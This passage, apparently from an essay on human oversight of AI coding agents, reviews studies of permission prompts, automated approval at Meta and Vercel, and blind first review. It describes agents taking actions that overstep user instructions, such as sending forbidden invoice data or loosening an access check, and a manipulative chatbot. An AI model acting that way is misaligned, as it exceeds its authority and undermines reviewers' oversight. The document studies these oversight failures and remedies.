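In the second group, the model referred ten actions to participants instead of blocking them. Blocking all ten would have stopped all seven actions that overstepped, along with three of the 11 necessary ones. Participants approved those three necessary actions nearly nine times in ten, but they also approved the overstepping ones almost half the time. Having fewer prompts than the first group did not make them stricter, though the study took only about 11 minutes, which gave nobody much time to tire.

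### Showing what an action will do

Yan's first group blocked 60% of the overstepping actions, while Anthropic's testers stopped 14% of the dangerous commands. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but one likely reason for the gap is that Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. A command is harder to judge, and the prompt may not contain the information the reviewer needs.

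*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv". The recipient is allowed and the file name looks harmless, so nobody could tell from the request alone that the agent has filled the file with individual invoices.

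Eighty volunteers each received one of four kinds of prompt, with 20 people per kind. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
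| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the missing facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence seemed to reduce forbidden approvals further, by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but that difference could be chance (95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more). People also became slightly more reluctant to approve legitimate requests.

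In the auditor example, the last kind of prompt included a statement that the agent had built the attachment from individual invoice rows, with links to the steps where it did so. It did not call the request safe or dangerous. A reviewer can check such a statement in a few seconds, unlike a bare "low risk". The statement can still mislead if the software behind it is wrong. In a separate test, that software recognised 107 of 120 violations. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but mistaken summary could cause automation bias, and they propose an experiment with deliberately wrong summaries.

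The volunteers made only 12 decisions each, so the experiment can't show whether more informative prompts still help once users get used to them. These prompts also take longer to read. At 200 prompts a day, the short description would take a user about 54 minutes and the consequence view nearly two hours. Few people would keep that up, so more informative prompts are practical only if something else handles the routine commands.

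### Do agents wear down the people who supervise them?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better prompts are not enough, because the way companies design agents gradually makes people worse at supervising them. A user who can't keep up with an agent's fast stream of plans, commands and results starts to rely on quick cues, such as whether an explanation reads well. As the agent takes over more of the work, she also gets less practice and knows less about the state of the project. This leaves her least able to step in when a rare failure requires it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

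The last step in their argument is about training. Companies can use people's approvals to judge and improve their agents. If tired users approve work that looks smooth and confident, training may reward agents for producing more of it, which would make careful review even harder.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. The testers' decline over a session fits the claim about fatigue. Most of the evidence for a lasting loss of skill comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop only as a possibility.

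They also answer several objections. One is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. Another is that clearer explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that reading an explanation takes attention, which users are running out of. The results from Hossain and colleagues fit this answer, since better information more than halved approvals of forbidden requests, but people still approved about a quarter of those requests.

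Their own remedies include limiting what an agent may do without permission, letting it finish a batch of work before a person reviews it, and making reviewers take breaks. They also suggest having reviewers record a judgement before they see the agent's recommendation, and planting known errors to check whether reviewers notice them.

Auto mode follows part of this advice by saving the user's attention for fewer decisions, but it also removes the routine work that would keep her informed. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he usually has three or four sessions running in auto mode and checks in when he needs to. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row in one of them, he has to judge a disputed command in a task he may not have been watching. He may look harder than the testers did, because the interruption warns him that something may be wrong.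 We can't determine this from their results, because they had been approving commands throughout the session, while he may not have seen a prompt for hours.

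## Automatic approval of low-risk code changes at Meta

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, also automates the approval of some finished code, which Claude Code's auto mode does not do. Its RADAR system (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which Adams and colleagues described in May 2026, merges changes without prior human review if it rates them low-risk. In many cases nobody reviews them afterwards either. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day.

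### One change on its way through RADAR

Suppose an agent in RACER, Meta's tool for routine code maintenance, deletes a function that no program at Meta uses any more. The agent follows a "runbook", a prepared set of instructions for one kind of task. It makes the edit and runs its checks in an isolated test environment, then submits the change.

RADAR first considers where the change came from. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents (failures in live services) in the past 60 days. Over the same period, people must have rejected or reverted few of its changes, and enough must have merged to make the record meaningful. Daily limits range from 10 to 2,000 changes per runbook. Meta permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents. It also excludes runbooks with "test" in their names, so that automation doesn't rewrite tests without human review.

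Next, the change must pass static rules, which exclude anything that touches open-source code, code covered by US financial-reporting law, or code that needs extra reviews. The Diff Risk Score then ranks the change by how likely it is to cause an incident. A threshold of P20 admits the safest 20% of changes, and P50 admits the safest 50%.

If the change passes, a language model reads it and sorts every edit into a category. Removing dead code, tidying the format and adding tests are safe categories. Bugs, large restructuring and security holes are signs of risk, and a single one rules out automatic approval. To approve the change, the model must place every edit in a safe category and report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Adams and colleagues do not report how often changes with a score of 8 are sound, so the score is a cut-off and not an 80% probability that the change is sound.

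They also list a "deterministic validation" stage, which applies fixed rules, but barely describe it. The approved change then merges after a set waiting period, during which a person can still reject it. A change that fails at any stage goes to a human reviewer.

The route depends on the source:

| Source of the change | Usual risk threshold | Does a language model read each change? | Human review |
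|---|---|---|---|
| Script that always makes the same edit | None | No | Of the script, not of each change |
| Script that uses AI to write its edits | P20 | Yes | None required |
| Runbook on Meta's approved list | P50 | Yes | None required |
| Other eligible runbook | P20 | Yes | None required |
| Human author | P5 | Yes | After merging, unless RADAR waives it |

Organisations within Meta can set their own thresholds, and one has relaxed the threshold for bots so far that the score hardly filters their changes. Authors can merge human-written changes immediately and leave the review until later, or wait for a reviewer. If a change also meets stricter criteria, RADAR waives the later review.

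The online shop's pull request would probably count as human-written, because a developer started the agent and would submit the work. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the line between the two categories is blurred. The language model should detect the loosened check, because its signs of risk include ways around access controls. If it missed the check and the score was low enough, the change could go live before anyone else read it.

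### How the Diff Risk Score works

Meta developed the score for code freezes, periods such as the week of Black Friday when it held back most changes to avoid failures. The score let engineers merge the safer changes. Meta (2025) reports that engineers merged over 10,000 changes during one freeze in 2024, with minimal impact on live services.

In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained several models on past code changes, some of which had caused incidents. Meta's experts trace each incident to its cause, so the training data were more reliable than usual for such research. One model used about a dozen facts, including the number of files edited, the author's experience and whether a file had been involved in an earlier incident. Another was a language model that read the code.

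The researchers tested the models on about 181,000 changes from 2023, with 305 incidents. The riskiest half of the changes contained 84.6% of the incidents when ranked by the simpler model and 88.5% when ranked by the best language model. The safest half therefore had between a fifth and an eighth of the incident rate of the riskiest half, although people reviewed the code in both.

A clean 60-day record is weak evidence of safety unless the automation made many changes in that time. About 0.17% of the changes in these data caused an incident. An automation with that rate would get through 500 changes without an incident 43% of the time. It would need about 1,800 clean changes before we could be reasonably sure that it was safer than average. A busy runbook can make that many changes in a day, but a small one may not make them in 60 days. Adams and colleagues do not give the minimum number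 of changes that Meta requires.

The other part of the record is how often people reject a runbook's changes. This rate is less informative once RADAR begins approving the changes, because people may no longer be reading them.

### One fiftieth of the incidents

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it merged had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

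This does not show that automated review is as good as human review, because the changes RADAR handles were safer to begin with. In the older data, choosing the safest half by risk score alone produced a gap of five to eight times. The current score is better, placing 60% of incident-causing changes in the riskiest 10%, compared with 42% for the best model in 2024. RADAR also excludes sensitive code and applies stricter thresholds than P50 to many sources, and many of its changes come from automations that have already proved harmless. These filters could account for the whole difference, even if the language model added nothing. They would also explain why incidents fell much further than reverts, since Meta trained the score to predict incidents.

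The revert and incident rates also look lower because Adams and colleagues divided by all the changes RADAR reviewed. RADAR merged only 62% of them, and a change that never merges can't cause an incident. If the other 38% never merged, the rates per merged change would be 1.6 times as high, or just over half the usual revert rate and about one thirtieth of the usual incident rate. Human reviewers probably accepted many of the other changes, so the correction should be smaller.

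The paper contains no comparison that adjusts for risk. The closest substitute is a footnote about the incidents that RADAR's changes caused. Experts examined all of these incidents. The wording is unclear, but they seem to have concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. People who know the outcome usually overestimate how easy a fault was to spot, so this conclusion is more persuasive than it first appears. But the experts were judging their own company's system, the paper does not explain how they decided, and they considered only incidents, not the more common faults that led to reverts.

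### Relaxing the threshold

Meta later raised the risk threshold from P25 to P50, so RADAR could approve changes that had previously gone to human reviewers. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes afterwards, but they do not give the earlier rate, so we can't tell how much the new threshold increased it.

They conclude that safety did not suffer. Their evidence is the same one third and one fiftieth, calculated over all 535,000 changes, with no separate figures for before and after the threshold changed. An overall rate can hide a problem among the newly admitted changes. Suppose 300,000 changes under the old threshold caused six incidents, and 30,000 newly admitted ones caused three. The overall rate would rise only from 2.0 to 2.7 per 100,000, although the new changes were five times as likely to cause an incident. To judge the decision, Meta would need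 the incident rate for changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles.

### Low-risk changes with and without a review

A smaller company has published the kind of comparison that Meta's paper lacks. Vercel, which hosts websites and sells AI tools to developers, used a language model to label pull requests "high" or "low" risk, then let its agent approve the low-risk ones. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* gives these figures:

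| Pull requests | Number | Reverted |
|---|---|---|
| All, before the experiment | not given | 1.7% |
| Low-risk, reviewed by a person | 513 | 2 (0.39%) |
| Low-risk, not reviewed by a person | 671 | 0 |

The low-risk changes that were reviewed had less than a quarter of the usual revert rate. Comparing automatically approved changes with all other changes would therefore have made the software seem responsible for safety that came from selecting low-risk changes.

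The last two rows include only two reverts, too few to show which arrangement is safer. If reviews made no difference, both reverts would still fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. Reviews of low-risk changes were optional, so engineers may have asked for them when a change looked tricky. 70% of these reviews contained no comments, so Vercel was mostly comparing no review with a light one.

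For a time, Vercel's "low risk" label was only advisory. Engineers saw it but still had to review every pull request. Vercel does not report whether they read the labelled ones less carefully.

### The case for a gate

If reviewers already approve whatever the software calls safe, there is a good argument for letting the software approve those changes itself. Before its experiment, Vercel found that people had approved over half of its pull requests without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. With automatic approval, the record at least shows that software approved the change. The company can then count the software's mistakes separately, and whoever set the threshold is accountable for them. GitHub already lets administrators make this choice for Copilot's assessments.

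Authors also remain responsible for their changes. RADAR accepts human-written changes only from people attached to an on-call team, which deals with failures in live services. PyTorch (2026), an open-source machine-learning project, planned its own version of RADAR for maintainers who could already approve changes to the files concerned. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that this version, GreenLight, now approves maintainers' pull requests. Anthropic's Claude Code team, which tries to minimise human review time without increasing reverts or incidents, has the rule "You land it, you own it" (Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*). Such rules make it clear whom to call when something breaks, but they may do less to prevent the fault. In the cockpit experiments, pilots did not check more carefully just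 because someone had made them accountable.

Automatically approving low-risk changes can also free reviewers' attention for riskier ones. Adams and colleagues give this as a main purpose of RADAR but do not measure whether it happened. At Vercel, the average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five. Large high-risk changes got their first review after 9 hours instead of 25, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Vercel's software had also begun posting its risk assessments on pull requests, which may have caused some of the rise in security concerns. The share of high-risk changes that people approved with hardly any scrutiny stayed at about 12%.

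In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues found that warnings can direct attention without blocking a change. Their randomised trial at Meta covered 15,794 changes in the riskiest 5%. For half of them, the system assigned an extra reviewer and asked authors for a reason if they wanted to merge without that person's approval. Reviewers wrote 6% more comments on these changes than on the other half, and authors abandoned 13% more of them and brought more below the high-risk threshold. However, authors can sometimes improve a risk score without making the code safer, and the researchers did not count faults.

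The trial supports using the score to flag risky changes, but not labeling the rest "safe" and hoping people still read them. A warning also adds work without freeing up time for it, whereas a gate frees up time by removing other reviews.

### What a gate can miss

A fault in a change wrongly rated low-risk stays hidden until it causes trouble, as with the mammograms in Córdoba that no radiologist read. This matters most if the software that writes the code and the software that approves it have the same weaknesses. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) asks what independent evidence is left when one model writes a change and another approves it. Two checks that each miss 20% of faults will together miss 4% if their failures are unrelated, but 20% if they miss the same faults. RADAR's risk score adds some independence because it was trained on real incidents.

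Research by another team at Meta raises concern about the language model. In *From Code Review to Code Critique*, Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026) found that security accounted for 19.1% of human review comments but only 2.0% of comments by Meta's AI reviewer. The comparison is uneven because the human sample included only comments that code authors had acted on. More worryingly, when tested on 208 AI-assisted changes in which human reviewers had found a real problem, the AI reviewer flagged only 24% as needing a comment.

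Adams and colleagues list the same reviewer, DCR, as part of RADAR's language-model stage. RADAR handles simpler changes and requires a confident approval, so its miss rate may be far from 76%. But a lack of comments from DCR is poor evidence that a change is sound.

Human review also spreads knowledge of the code through a team, and some of that is lost when changes are approved automatically. Adams and colleagues say a network analysis shows that the loss is acceptable so far, because the changes RADAR handles differ from the ones people usually review, but they do not present the analysis. The claim is plausible for deleted functions and reformatted files, which teach a colleague very little. It becomes less plausible as the threshold rises. Some teams have accepted the loss. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90%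 of that product's code and that nobody keeps a complete picture of it. A comprehension audit like the one Bodkin and colleagues propose would show whether such a team could still explain the important parts of its code.

A gate may even act as a safety label on the changes it does not approve. A reviewer who knows that software has sorted the queue may assume that it has already caught the obvious faults in the changes she sees. She could be wrong, because a change that breaks a static rule goes to a person before RADAR's language model has assessed it. She has better reason to think that the remaining changes are riskier than average. But removing the safest half of the changes in the 2023 data would have raised the share that caused incidents only from 0.17% to 0.30%. She would still see about 330 harmless changes for each harmful one, so she could still become habituated.

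Reviews after merging have a similar weakness, since the code is already live and nothing seems to have gone wrong. Adams and colleagues do not report how many of these reviews took place or what they found. Human reviewers can also miss problems in changes flagged as risky. At Vercel, the only rollback that involved an incident came from a change that the software had rated high-risk and a human reviewer had approved.

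### ARCTIC and review by the author

ARCTIC, the system that Maddila and colleagues built, leaves the decision to a person, the change's own author. It first infers what the developer wanted, mainly from their conversation with the coding agent. A model that has not seen this conversation then describes what the code does, and another model compares that description with the inferred intent and gives a "drift" score from 0 to 100. A feature called Spotlight lists the parts of the change that most need checking. If the change qualifies, the author can attest that it is correct and merge it, with or without a colleague's review afterwards.

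Comparing intent with result is well suited to catching a fault like the shop's. The developer asked for a faster page, so a change in who may open an order should stand out. This works only if the model's description of the code includes the loosened check.

A low drift score and an empty Spotlight list together serve as an advisory safety label, which the change's author sees before deciding. In the test on 208 changes with known problems, Spotlight flagged 58%, far more than the older AI reviewer. The other 42% would have looked clear. Spotlight also raised more false alarms, which the published averages obscure. Those averages imply that it wrongly flagged about 38% of the 90 problem-free changes, compared with about 5% for the older reviewer. Maddila and colleagues did not test how many faults authors catch when the list is empty.

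Seeing the drift score seemed to influence authors. Those who saw it reduced their drift by 5.8 points more from one version of a change to the next than those who did not. But the authors who saw the score had chosen to use the new interface, and the reduction was measured using ARCTIC's own score.

During the rollout in spring 2026, Maddila and colleagues tracked defects and reverts. They attributed no defects to self-reviewed changes, but the revert rate for these changes was 0.33%, about twice the 0.17% for ordinary changes. They call this rate "slightly elevated" and acceptable for an early version. If ARCTIC were selecting safer changes, its revert rate should have been lower than usual, as RADAR's was.

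Neither figure is very informative without the number of self-reviewed changes, which the paper does not give. A single revert in 300 changes would be a rate of 0.33%. If defects were as rare as the incidents in the 2023 data, 300 changes would produce none about 60% of the time, no matter how poorly their authors had checked them. The programme was also voluntary, and authors completed the self-review for only 37% of eligible changes. They may have sent the changes they doubted to a colleague, which would make the results look better than if every author had to review alone.

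## Hiding the verdict until the reviewer has decided

Authors who use ARCTIC see its drift score before they decide whether to merge. A team can reverse that order with a blind first review, in which the reviewer records a decision before seeing the automated verdict. Tufano and colleagues recommended this order for code, and Mitchell and colleagues suggested it for agents in general. In experiments, people who decide first tend to follow the software less, but some ignore it even when it is right.

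### The shop's pull request, reviewed blind

The software rates the online shop's pull request as usual but hides the rating from the reviewer. She reads the developer's request and the four edited files, then records whether she approves and why, including which files she read and what she checked in each. The system locks that entry and only then shows her the rating, "low risk". If she changes her decision, the log keeps both versions and her reason for switching.

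In this order, the label can't affect her first decision, either by anchoring her judgment or by drawing her attention away from the fourth file. If she notices the loosened check, she will have objected to it in writing before she sees the software's contrary verdict.

The log can also show when a recommendation changes a reviewer's decision. If she sees the recommendation first and agrees with it, nobody can tell whether she followed it or would have reached the same view alone. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) gives this as a reason for having workers choose before they saw an AI's advice, since every switch then shows up in the data.

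Even if the label is hidden, sorting the queue by risk would reveal it, and so would setting a shorter time target for low-risk changes. The reviewer also still sees the agent's description of its work and the passing tests. She needs both to understand the change, but they can reassure her in much the same way as a label.

A blind review can't make a tired reviewer attentive. Anthropic's testers saw no safety label and still approved 86% of the dangerous commands. If the shop's reviewer skims the files, approves them and then sees "low risk", the result is the same as before, and she has had to fill in an extra form. Giving reasons may help a little, but visa officers in Croydon also had to justify their decisions, and many of their notes followed a template. The shop's reviewer may even read less carefully the first time if she expects the software to catch what she misses.

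### Deciding first about a plate of food

Deciding first is one kind of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three kinds in an online experiment with 199 people. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested an answer and explained it, but in a quarter of the questions it missed the right ingredient.

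Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, participants either answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. Others worked without AI. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient. Its last row can be calculated from the first two.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
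|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct when the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, and the share of people who followed its wrong suggestion fell from 64% to 48%. But people without AI still did much better on those questions. Forcing also seems to have led to slightly fewer correct answers when the AI was right, a trade-off that *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also points out. At these rates, forcing would reduce the total number of correct answers if the AI was right more than about 80% of the time. It could still be worthwhile in a safety review, where approving a harmful change is usually worse than querying a sound one.

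The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, and Buçinca and colleagues do not give separate results for people who answered first. Those people gave their first answers without help, so about half of those answers should have been correct, as in the group without AI. If their final score was near the average of 27%, they must have abandoned nearly half of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them. Recording a decision first doesn't stop a reviewer from abandoning it if she can change it and trusts the software more than herself.

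This experiment gives little reason to reserve blind review for people who enjoy thinking hard, although forcing is supposed to suit them. Forcing improved the choice of ingredient almost as much for other participants (from 9% to 26%) as for those who said they enjoy thinking hard (from 8% to 29%). On the full task, which also included choosing a substitute, it significantly helped only that second group.

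### Radiologists who hardly changed their minds

Professionals reacted quite differently. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists examine 40 X-rays of dogs and say which of 33 possible findings were present in each. Eleven saw the AI's results with the image. The other eight finished their own reading first and could revise it after seeing the results.

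The AI gave every finding a confidence score and flagged those that scored at least 60%. Radiologists who saw the flags at once reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who decided first. The evidence for that gap is fairly weak (p = 0.07 in a one-sided test), but a narrower comparison supports it. Findings that scored just above 60% should look much like those just below, except that they carry a flag:

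| AI's confidence score | Reported, AI shown at once | Reported, own reading first |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59%, no flag | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65%, flag | 48% | 40% |

The rate rose by 28 points with the flags visible and by 15 points among radiologists who had decided first. Since the second group revised almost none of its decisions, most of its 15 points must come from real differences between the findings. So the flag itself probably added about 13 points.

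The missing flag is the closer parallel to a safety label. Radiologists who saw the AI's results immediately reported slightly fewer of the findings just below the cut-off, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Among findings that experts usually agree on, they missed 27% of those the AI had missed, compared with 25% for the radiologists who decided first. With so few radiologists, the real difference could be considerably larger than two points or be in the opposite direction. So the experiment shows that deciding first reduces the influence of a warning, but it doesn't show that deciding first prevents the omissions a false "low risk" label might cause.

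After seeing the AI's results, the radiologists who had decided first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. This was a poor use of the software. The published accuracy rates, 94% for the AI and 90% for these radiologists, imply that the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements that remained. (The standard for "right" was a majority vote of other radiologists, who often disagreed among themselves.)

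Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished analysis takes effort, and that people dislike reversing a decision. The task probably added to that effort, since each image had 33 answers to reconsider. German radiologists in PRAIM accepted 48% of the safety-net alerts they saw after their own reading, but those alerts appeared only when the radiologist had found nothing suspicious and the software strongly disagreed. A code-review tool could likewise interrupt a reviewer only over a serious disagreement and log its other results.

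Earlier research on lay people also found mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one experiment in which making predictions before seeing an algorithm's advice slightly improved accuracy. In another, which Fogliato ran with two other researchers, the order made no detectable difference.

### How much the second look must achieve

Whether a blind first review beats an ordinary label depends largely on what happens after the reveal. As before, let m be the share of harmful changes that the software labels safe, and h0 the reviewer's unaided catch rate. Let r be the share of her missed faults that she corrects when the software flags the change, and w the share of her correct objections that she withdraws when the software wrongly calls the change safe. Then

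catch rate with blind first review = h0 + (1 − m) × (1 − h0) × r − m × h0 × w

The earlier example had m = 0.2 and h0 = 0.5. Of 100 harmful changes, the reviewer caught 68 when she saw the labels from the start, including four of the 20 that the software had mislabelled. Three ways of responding to the reveal give these results:

| Response to the verdict | r | w | Total caught | Caught among the 20 mislabelled |
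|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never changes her mind | 0.05 | 0.05 | 51.5 | 9.5 |
| Gives way half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 65 | 5 |
| Usually heeds warnings, seldom drops an objection | 0.8 | 0.1 | 81 | 9 |

A stubborn reviewer gains hardly anything from the software, and one who changes her decision to match the label half the time does slightly worse overall than with ordinary labels. In every row, however, the reviewer catches more of the mislabelled changes than she would if she saw the label first. Blind review therefore best suits a team that worries about faults the software tends to miss, such as the shop's loosened check.

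The third row suggests making it harder, in the final step, to withdraw an objection than to raise one. A team could let the reviewer change an approval to an objection with one click, but ask for a specific reason, other than the software's low-risk label, before she withdraws an objection.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for having a person and an AI judge each case independently, with a human approving the final choice. The first person then doesn't have to compare the two judgments, whereas a person advised by an AI has to work out when its advice is wrong. A software team could send disagreements to a second reviewer, who would see both opinions without being told which was the AI's. This would take a second reviewer's time only on changes where the first reviewer and the AI disagree.

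### Other ways of making people think

Making people stop and think does not reliably reduce the influence of bad advice. In a study by Vejandla and colleagues (2026), 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports that three methods of forcing people to think failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. One possible reason is that a bias may be invisible in any single case. A recommendation to treat someone as dangerous can look reasonable by itself, even if the AI makes it too often about one group. Similarly, in code review, a label might be consistently too lenient about permission checks, and a reviewer might not discover this by thinking harder about one pull request.

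Poonsiriwong and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, such as favouring particular brands. Without any protection, people followed 71.7% of its manipulative recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation lowered this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other figures. Requiring a response showed no benefit over the warning alone, although with 30 people per group the researchers could have missed a modest one.

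Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing methods on AI execution plans, which list the steps a system proposes to follow and so are closer to an agent's work. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which had an error planted in the plan. They rated how ready the AI's work was, then rated it again and wrote feedback. Between the two ratings, one group answered a question about what the AI had assumed in choosing a step. A second group answered a question about what would happen if an important step failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

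People prompted to consider assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people prompted to consider what might go wrong accepted it most often. The difference between those two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. So the experiment gives some reason to prefer the assumptions prompt to the other, but no clear evidence that either is better than no prompt.

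Even the first conclusion is uncertain, because the statistical model that adjusts for tasks and individual differences gives the opposite result. In the raw figures, the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback, followed by the group with both prompts, the control group and the what-if group. The model reverses that order exactly, with the assumptions group's odds of accurate feedback less than half the control group's. Tasks with planted errors also appear easier in the model, although raw accuracy on them was lower. This might mean that the researchers accidentally modelled inaccurate rather than accurate answers. If so, considering assumptions would have roughly doubled the odds of accurate feedback. Someone would need to recheck the analysis before a team relied on either result.

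Participants found the what-if prompt more helpful, even though those who used it accepted more faulty work than the other participants did. Everyone had read the AI's plan and draft before answering a prompt, so this was not a blind review. A similar prompt for the shop's reviewer would be "What does this change assume about who may open an order?", which could be included in the form she fills in before the verdict appears.

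Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Of the designs meant to improve this, seven had positive effects, five had negative effects and six had no clear effect. In 20 of the experiments, people decided in more than one step, usually answering before and after the advice. Researchers do this to measure how much the advice changes people's answers, so most of these experiments don't test whether answering first itself helps. Twenty of the experiments also used novices, which means that much of the evidence about professionals comes from the small group of veterinary radiologists.

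### What it costs to read everything blind

The radiologists who decided first took no longer overall, at about 190 seconds per image in both groups. That probably won't hold for labelled pull requests. Both groups of radiologists had to answer the same 33 questions about every image, whereas a "low risk" label is useful mainly because it lets the reviewer read less.

Suppose a reviewer spends three minutes on a change labelled "low risk" and would spend ten if she couldn't see the label. For 800 such changes, hiding every label would raise her reading time from 40 hours to 133. The software could still warn her after she decided, but it could no longer show her which changes to read more closely, and that is the main reason for sorting them.

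People may also dislike the procedure. The radiologists who decided first called the AI useful for 17% of images and rated it 2.5 out of 7 for speeding up their work, compared with 36% and 4.2 in the other group. They barely changed their answers, which probably explains why they saw little use in the AI. Buçinca and colleagues found milder reactions: participants rated the forcing designs as somewhat more complex but did not trust or like them significantly less.

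The log can also discourage reviewers from changing their minds. *Barriers to AI Adoption* notes that showing advice after a first choice makes workers aware that someone can track when they adopt it. A reviewer who changes her decision leaves a record that the software found something she had missed. If her manager treats that as a failure, she has a reason to defend her first decision. Bernstein's radiologists faced the opposite pressure, to agree with the AI, because the file kept its verdict and would have shown that they had overruled it. A team that wants reviewers to reconsider honestly should use the log to study the labels rather than to rank the reviewers.

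### Hiding the label on a random 5%

A team can save time by hiding only a random 5% of the labels until the reviewer has decided. In the example above, this means reading 40 of the 800 labelled changes blind, which adds less than five hours instead of 93. Those 40 changes get a more independent review, but the main benefit is that the team can find out how the labels affect its review of the other 760.

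Random selection makes the two groups of changes similar on average, including in how many faults they contain and how hard those faults are to spot. This addresses the problem that Strigini and colleagues raised and the choices of viewer that complicated PRAIM. If reviewers stop more faults when they can't see the label, the difference is due to hiding the label or to chance.

Suppose a large company labels 40,000 changes "low risk" in a year, and 2.5% of them are harmful, as in the first example:

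| | Label hidden | Label visible |
|---|---|---|
| Changes labelled "low risk" | 2,000 | 38,000 |
| Harmful changes among them | 50 | 950 |
| Harmful changes that reviewers stop | 25 | 190 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 20% |
| Stopped per 1,000 changes reviewed | 12.5 | 5.0 |

Showing reviewers the label lowers their catch rate by 30 percentage points. At the blind rate, they would have stopped 475 of the 950 harmful changes, 285 more than the 190 they stopped with the label visible.

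The company won't know the second row, because nobody has identified the harmful changes that reviewers approved, but it can still compare the figures in the last row. If q is the unknown share of changes that are harmful, the harmful changes that reviewers stop make up q × 50% of all changes with the label hidden and q × 20% with it visible. The second figure is 0.4 times the first whatever q is, so the company can tell that showing the label reduces catches by 60%, but not what share of harmful changes reviewers catch when it is hidden. Someone who doesn't know which reviews were blind should confirm that each stopped change was harmful. Otherwise, a reviewer who just objects more often would look more effective. With these numbers, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 39% to 74%.

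Harmful changes are usually much rarer. If one labelled change in 1,000 were harmful, the 2,000 blind reviews would include about two harmful changes, far too few for a comparison. Hiding half of the labels for a limited period would give the same precision with less than a third as many changes, but most teams would still have too few naturally occurring faults. They could instead compare how often reviewers open every file or leave a comment, though neither directly measures how many faults reviewers miss.

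A company that hides labels only on supposedly safe changes will also see only the harm they do. In the first example, labels lowered the catch rate from 50% to 20% on mislabelled changes but raised it from 50% to 80% on flagged ones. The company therefore needs to hide a random share of the warnings too, at least until the reviewer's first decision. The overall effect is then

m × (hs − catch rate with "safe" hidden) + (1 − m) × (hf − catch rate with warning hidden)

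With m = 0.2, this comes to 0.2 × (−0.3) + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.18, or 18 more catches per 100 harmful changes, as in the first example. Hiding both kinds of verdict also prevents reviewers from inferring the software's verdict from a missing label. To estimate m, the company still needs to thoroughly check some changes that everyone approved.

The comparison should count needless objections as well as catches. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an experiment in which 290 people judged whether a theme was present in a text, used two measures from signal detection theory for this purpose. Let H be the share of harmful changes that a reviewer stops and F the share of harmless ones that she wrongly stops. Z converts a share into a distance on the normal curve. Then

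- sensitivity, d′ = Z(H) − Z(F), measures how well she tells harmful changes from harmless ones;
- the criterion, c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)], measures how reluctant she is to object.

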